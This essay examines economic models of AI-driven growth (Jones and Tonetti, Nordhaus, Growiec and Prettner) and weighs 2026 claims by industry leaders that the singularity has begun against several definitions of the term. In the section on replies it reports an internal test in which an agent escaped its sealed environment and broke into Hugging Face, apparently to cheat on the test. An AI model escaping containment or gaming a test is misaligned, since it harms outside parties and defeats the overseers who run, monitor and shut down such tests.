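Jones and Tonetti simulate future economic growth with a model in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If machines improve as fast as they have in American private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless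 some essential tasks always need people.

The slower case has three versions. In the first, machines eventually do everything; in the second, people always keep a few tasks; the third is in between. Their paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. After that, growth explodes in the first version and falls towards 0.5% a year in the second, the rate at which the model assumes people get better at their work. So whether machines can do the last task decides the outcome in this model, but only in the very long run.

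These results depend heavily on the choice of historical precedent. The faster case starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual trend, so the economy has not followed it so far. The slower case assumes AI will affect growth much as earlier technologies did. ShanghaiTech's *AI 对经济的影响、制度设计和经济学范式改变* (2026), a Chinese policy note, argues that AI differs from steam, electricity and the internet because it extends automation to thinking and judgement. If that is right, 150 years of steady growth are a poor guide to future growth.

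Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to whether bottlenecks seriously constrain growth. But both sides could accept the same bottleneck formula and still disagree about how quickly tasks will be automated. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario in the draft it discusses, because Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

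### Nordhaus's tests

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015; journal version 2021) looks for early signs of a singularity in economic data rather than simulating the future. It defines the singularity as a boundary beyond which rapid growth in computing and AI makes economic growth accelerate sharply. For Nordhaus, the key question is how well information can substitute for conventional inputs such as labour.

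Nordhaus proposed several tests of whether a singularity is approaching. On the demand side, he considered whether information-intensive products would come to absorb most spending. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* gives games, films and computers as examples of such products. On the supply side, productivity growth should speed up as a singularity approaches, and the share of income going to owners of capital should rise towards 100%, because machines would be doing the work. Productivity growth was slowing, however. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, which the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* takes to mean not before 2100.

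More recent figures allow a rough update:

- American income per person was still growing at its long-run rate of about 2% a year when Jones reviewed the data in 2026.
- Information technology accounts for less than 5% of the value American business adds, according to Jones, despite computers being everywhere.
- Capital's share of income in private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, by Jones and Tonetti's figures. At that pace it would reach 100% in about 2170.

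Of these signs, only the rise in capital's share points towards a singularity, and it may have other causes. The tests would also miss some singularities. In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, capital's share levels off at about a third even as machines take over nearly every task. If the three futures in Jones and Tonetti's slower case look alike for 75 years, today's data can't show which of them we are in. Nordhaus's results are good evidence that no acceleration had begun, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after machines match humans.

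### An economy that no longer needs people

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) connect parity and growth more directly than most economists do. They describe the singularity as a state in which the global economy and civilisation no longer need human input. The threshold is transformative AI, which they define as AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people.

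This is close to the parity definition, but with a narrower list of tasks and a stricter standard. On this view, the date matters because machines can then replace people in every essential task, so the economy can grow simply by building more machines. Until then, people and machines are complements, and adding machines without adding people brings smaller and smaller gains.

Growiec and Prettner expect output growth to rise towards the growth rate of general-purpose computing hardware, which they put at 20–30% a year. At 25%, the economy would double about every three years. They consider infinite output physically impossible.

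Their definition requires enough machines to be in use, so an economy could reach parity long before it stopped needing people. Their argument therefore supports the view that rapid growth is possible after parity, but how soon it would start depends on what happens once parity is reached.

### Why growth might stay ordinary after parity

A machine can equal a person at a job and still be too expensive to use. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task only when a machine costs no more than a worker to do it. A robot that rewires houses as well and as fast as an electrician, but costs $120 an hour to the electrician's $40, will find few buyers. The usual reply is that machines get cheaper. If the robot's cost halves every three years, it will undercut the electrician in just under five. But this argument depends on costs continuing to fall, and scarce energy or materials could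 keep them above the human wage.

Replacing a worker with an equally expensive machine saves nothing at first, so output doesn't jump. Jones and Tonetti find that the gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people, historically by at least three percentage points a year.

Energy and materials could become the next bottleneck. Machines need electricity, cooling and metals, and as Conversable Economist points out, AI will not create more land or natural resources. Growiec and Prettner reply that enough investment can overcome some of these constraints and that AI might find better sources of energy, but they then assume that energy will not hold growth back. The physical limit is far away. Sunlight brings the Earth roughly 5,000 times as much energy as people use, so at 25% growth a year, with no gains in efficiency, it would take nearly 40 years to need all of it. The more immediate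 limit is how quickly power stations and mines can be built, which could hold growth well below 25%.

Governments might also reserve some work for people, for example by requiring a licensed human to sign off on wiring or surgery. In the bottleneck model, a law that reserves 5% of essential tasks for people has the same effect as machines being unable to do them. Growiec and Prettner doubt that such limits would last, because firms that kept people in charge would lose out to competitors that didn't. Their argument is more convincing for traded goods than for local services, because a foreign factory can undercut a domestic one, but a foreign firm can't use robots to rewire houses in a country that bans robot electricians.

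Adoption takes time even when nobody forbids it. Electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, and productivity can stagnate or fall while firms reorganise. After parity, however, machines could do much of the reorganising, including retraining staff and redesigning factories. People would still have to agree to the changes, and they may be slow to trust a machine with a hospital or a power grid. Slow adoption is a better reason to expect a delay of decades than to expect that growth will never speed up.

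Finally, people may still want other people to provide some services. Jones gives the arts, music and sports as examples. As machines make everything else cheaper, a growing share of spending could go to these services. Overall growth is roughly the average growth of each kind of output, weighted by its share of spending. If machine-made output grows by 25% a year and human services by 0.5%, the economy grows by 5.4% when machine-made output takes 20% of spending, but by only 1.7% when that share falls to 5%. Coey (2025) replies that such slow overall growth is compatible with radical change across much of the economy and large gains in living standards.

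### Parity and faster growth compared

Growth can also speed up without parity. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, note that the Industrial Revolution raised global growth from near zero to over 2% a year, though its machines were nowhere near matching people at everything. A future speed-up could be much larger, even if machines still fell short of parity. If automating 90% of tasks raised output tenfold over 20 years, growth would average 12% a year. The table gives one scenario for each combination.

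| | Growth speeds up | Growth stays ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Machines match people at everything | Robots that cost less than people do every job, including building more robots, and output grows by 25% a year. | Robots match electricians and nurses but cost three times as much, so few employers use them, and output grows by 2% a year. |
| Machines do not match people at everything | AI takes over research and office work, and output grows by 12% a year for 20 years, while people still rewire old houses. | Machines take over about 2% of the remaining tasks each year, much as they have since 1950, and output grows by 2% a year. |

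## The claims of 2026 that the singularity has begun

In 2026 several technology industry leaders announced that the singularity had begun. Most didn't define the word, and the researchers who answered them used their own definitions, so people looking at the same events reached opposite conclusions.

### The announcements

*AI singularity explained* (Shivam) gives the dates of the statements made from March to July, and *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports those made in January, August and October.

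| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| January | Elon Musk, OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival | "we have entered the singularity" |
| 23 March | Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia | AGI is in effect already here |
| 20 May | Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind | humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity" |
| 22 July | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" |
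| 25 July | Sam Altman | "we are now, like, in the singularity" |
| August | Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe | the world "had entered the singularity" on 1 January |
| October | Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | the singularity began this year |
| by 29 November | Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google (unconfirmed) | self-improvement is happening "now, this month" |

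The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, points out that Musk had been saying much the same since 2017. Huang's claim, made on Lex Fridman's podcast, was about AGI. He has since dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Hassabis, speaking after Google's developer conference, called the current progress of AI agents a dress rehearsal, so he was saying that the singularity was near, not that it had begun.

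The July statements followed a security breach. During an internal test, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from its sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to cheat on the test. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk was replying to a post about recent AI advances, including the breach. Altman's interview on the Relentless podcast, in which he added, "This is the moment," came out three days later. Musk therefore posted first, though some accounts describe him as agreeing with Altman.

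Schmidt's remark has the weakest source. An X user posted it on 29 November, and Investment Watch Blog's *What is the singularity?* (2026) reproduces the post without saying where or when he spoke.

Google's current leaders claimed less that autumn. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, quotes co-founder Sergey Brin as saying on 14 October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Two weeks later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases. But in an interview for Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* he said the industry was "pretty far from the end state of RSI".

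### What the speakers seem to mean

Musk hinted at a criterion in late July, when he wrote that AI was "already superhuman at many things", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). This resembles the parity definition but replaces "everything" with "many things", which makes the singularity far too easy to reach. Computers were superhuman at arithmetic, chess and searching long texts by 1997, and few people would say the singularity began then.

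Altman's 2025 essay describes gradual change driven by a feedback loop between AI and AI research, so he seems to mean the beginning of an intelligence explosion. Axios uses a similar definition, the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Whether that moment has come depends almost entirely on what counts as beginning. An AI that makes its developers 1% faster meets the definition, and perhaps the chip-design software of the 1980s did too, since it helped engineers build better computers.

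Clark took his definition from Vinge, whom he quoted to the International Monetary Fund as describing the moment when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep pace. This is a mild version of the event horizon, since people who struggle to keep up with events may still foresee a good deal.

The Collisons admitted in their letter to Stripe's investors that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", but they gave an exact date. From January, the number of companies formed through one of Stripe's services more than doubled. New sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year, and the median new customer earned 50% more than the previous year's customers had at the same stage. Kahn also cites an analysis of census data that found 20% more one-person firms since 2025, but little change in the formation of larger firms. AI has probably made it easier to start a business alone. But Stripe's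 figures cover only its own customers, and one year's jump could be a one-time increase or the start of continuing acceleration.

The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* gives the singularity another meaning, the moment when AI becomes better than people at generating results. This is close to parity with humans, and a much stronger claim than the one in Altman's essay.

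### The replies

Business Insider asked researchers and writers about Altman's claim. Shivam reports five of the replies:

- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that neither he nor Altman really believed it, because Altman himself expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.
- Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity."
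- The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems can't keep learning as they work.
- Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto said that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they show comes from the people who set their objectives.
- James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman. He cited the Hugging Face breach as evidence that AI had "slipped from our control".

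(TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) credits Forbes with Russell's reply.)

Yampolskiy told Popular Science that the singularity is the point when machines take over science and engineering, making progress too quick to follow. He also said that experts in his own field can no longer tell what the state of the art is. So AI research already fits part of his definition, but machines haven't taken over the work. A field can also become impossible to follow just because too many people are publishing in it.

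Bostrom compares using current AI to working with a brilliant and very well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter make the same point more technically in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). A language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are fixed once training ends. The models that broke into Hugging Face therefore learned nothing from doing it. Riemer and Peter conclude that today's AI cannot make itself smarter.

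They are right about any single model, but Good's argument was about machines that design better successors, and a successor can have new parameters. Their stronger point is that people still start each training run and select the data.

Riemer and Peter also reject the idea that machines could "surpass" people, because there is no single scale of intelligence on which to compare them. This is a good objection to definitions that rely on an overall measure of intelligence, but not to the parity definition. If, as they say, AI is still hopeless at some things any child can do, it hasn't reached parity.

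Agrawal and Barrat raise the separate questions of whether machines have their own goals and whether people control them. A machine could match people at everything and still obey every instruction, and a much less capable one could escape from a badly built test environment.

Critics of Barrat's view mostly accept his facts. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were still pursuing a task people had set, and that OpenAI could shut them down. Marcus adds that someone at OpenAI had launched the test without the usual safeguards. But the intrusion lasted a weekend, and TechCentral notes that OpenAI identified its own agent only days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Being able to shut down a model doesn't help while nobody knows that it needs to be shut down. The breach is serious evidence about security, but it provides little evidence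 about parity or self-improvement.

### The definitions applied to the present

The table applies five definitions to the evidence available at the end of November 2026.

| Definition | What people would have to observe | Have they observed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Machines do every listed task at least as well as the human comparator, and continue to | No. The best AI equals or beats the freelancer on 41% of projects in the Remote Labor Index |
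| Exponential growth | A constant doubling time | Roughly, on some measures, but this doesn't single out a date |
| Hyperbolic growth | Doubling times that keep shrinking towards a fixed date | No. Progress sped up once, in 2024 |
| Intelligence explosion | AI progress that keeps accelerating without growing human input | No. AI does a large share of the work, but people direct it |
| Event horizon | People cannot foresee events because minds greater than theirs shape them | No. Forecasts have failed, but not for that reason |

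Parity is the easiest to rule out, because it fails if there is even one task at which computers don't match humans. Marcus mentions employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehired people. This is weaker evidence than a test score, since some employers may have rehired because the AI was too expensive, not because it did the work badly.

The exponential test is the only one that AI comes close to passing, but this is little evidence that the singularity has begun. Schmidt's remark, if he made it, illustrates the problem. The quotation breaks off at "This is the moment when the slope", and the slope of an exponential curve is always rising, so a rising slope can't mark a particular moment as the beginning.

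Model release dates show how a few data points can suggest a hyperbola. According to figures from Forbes that Shivam cites, Anthropic took 444 days between one leading model and the next, then 186 days, then 73. Each gap was about 40% as long as the one before. If that had continued, the next gaps would have been 29, 12 and 5 days, and infinitely many releases would have fitted into the following seven weeks. Instead, the average gap in 2026 has been about 60 days. Release dates depend partly on marketing, so even a real hyperbola might show little about what the models can do.

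The evidence for an intelligence explosion is harder to interpret. Shivam describes an experiment in which Anthropic's agents worked on an open problem in AI safety. They closed 97% of the gap between the starting performance and the best possible performance, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic itself said that its models were still much worse at choosing goals, and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

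According to therandomarchivist, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement on 17 November. The rating describes what the model can contribute and doesn't show that progress is accelerating. In *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, Woodhouse reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that its pace of progress could be twice that of 2024–2025, which he thinks would largely meet the company's own definition of recursive self-improvement. A doubled pace would be a large change, but to support the claim that the singularity has begun, it would have to keep rising, and because of AI rather than extra staff and computing power.

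Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, argues that a feedback loop has started, because AI is producing new knowledge and people are using some of it to build better AI. In six days of November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about computation. A Stanford physicist posted a theory of quantum gravity developed over months with GPT-6 Astra. Bauschard says that nobody has independently checked several of these claims.

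One of his examples has held up under checking and also concerns the computation behind AI itself. That computation consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. For tables with n rows and n columns, the number of arithmetic steps grows as a power of n. In October OpenAI released a proof that this power is at most 2.25, where the previous record was about 2.37, and independent mathematicians have since written up the argument and extended it. For n = 10,000, the lower power alone would reduce the number of steps by a factor of 10,000^0.12, or about three. But the number of steps also depends on a constant multiplier, which was so large in earlier record-setting methods that they are useless in practice. The proof is new knowledge, but whether it will make AI cheaper or better is still unknown.

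The mathematics did surprise forecasters. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 expected machines to need 27 years to solve problems of this difficulty. If the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, it took three, with a mathematician's help. But a failed forecast doesn't by itself show that a superhuman mind is at work, since people also fail to predict wars and financial crises.

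### Crossing a horizon without noticing

Bostrom's comparison with a black hole gives a reason not to expect a clear sign that the singularity has begun. The Week quotes him as saying that someone falling in will at some point "glide over the hole's event horizon" and be cut off forever from the rest of the universe, though to them "everything still seems the same as before". The traveller notices nothing at the horizon because it is defined only by where they can still go.

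Vinge used the horizon for the limit of what people can foresee, while Bostrom uses it for a point of no return. If the comparison is right, daily life seeming normal is not evidence against Altman's claim. But Altman also couldn't have known that "this is the moment".

A boundary can be measurable even if nobody notices crossing it. Suppose a river speeds up towards a waterfall, and a rower can row at most two metres a second. The point of no return is where the current reaches that speed. The water there looks the same as the water just upstream, but anyone with a current meter can find the place. Physicists can likewise calculate the horizon of a black hole, which has a radius of about three kilometres for each solar mass if the hole isn't spinning. Nobody has such a formula for AI, or an agreed account of what would become irreversible.

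Some useful definitions can only be applied in retrospect. In December 2008, the committee that dates American recessions announced that one had begun in December 2007. Historians can work with that delay, but the announcement came too late for anyone deciding in the spring of 2008 whether to buy a house. A definition of the singularity that people could apply only in retrospect would also be useful for writing history but nearly useless for policy. If nobody could apply it even then, it would have no practical use.

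Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, told TechCentral that the public might miss the threshold because much of the evidence will at first be inside AI companies. The public knows how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes only because the company chose to publish the figure. Governments could remedy this problem, unlike Bostrom's, by requiring companies to disclose such measurements.

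Governments can make policy without agreeing on what "singularity" means. In July more than 1,100 researchers at leading AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development, for use if automated AI research starts to compound faster than institutions can track it. That condition is also vague, but people could define it numerically.

### Disagreements about facts and about the word

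Two people who expect the same observations but disagree about whether the singularity has begun are disagreeing about what the word means. If Russell has Altman's forecast right, for example, both think that AI doesn't yet do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research and that it might by 2028. They differ over whether "in the singularity" describes the years before that, and no experiment could settle this. Brin's treadmill and Pichai's distant end state are also compatible, because Brin is describing the start of a process and Pichai is describing its end.

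Rosman and Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at the firm Bridge Capital, both told TechCentral that the test is recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about the facts. Sidley thinks that AI has already passed the test, because Claude will design and write the next Claude with human oversight "only at the edges", though this is a forecast. Rosman isn't confident that the singularity has begun. The development of the next Claude could settle the disagreement, if Anthropic discloses which work Claude did and which work people did.

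Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure is comparable with Tadepalli's, that implies a return of 0.1 to 0.2, below the threshold of one, while Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency is 1.07. In that case they can't both be right, and better data on AI research should show which is closer.

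Hoque, in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, asks separately whether machines have surpassed people and whether progress has accelerated as a result. He says machines have surpassed people in some narrow domains but not in general. He cites Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who calls language models "basically" a dead end on the way to superintelligence. He also cites a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is weak evidence about the models in this dispute because it predates all of them. LeCun's prediction is about what language models will be able to do, so it could turn out to be wrong however "singularity" is defined.

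Huang announced AGI in March but now calls the singularity made up. If that AGI could do everything that people can, then under the parity definition he was announcing the singularity, and his two positions concern the same thing under different names.
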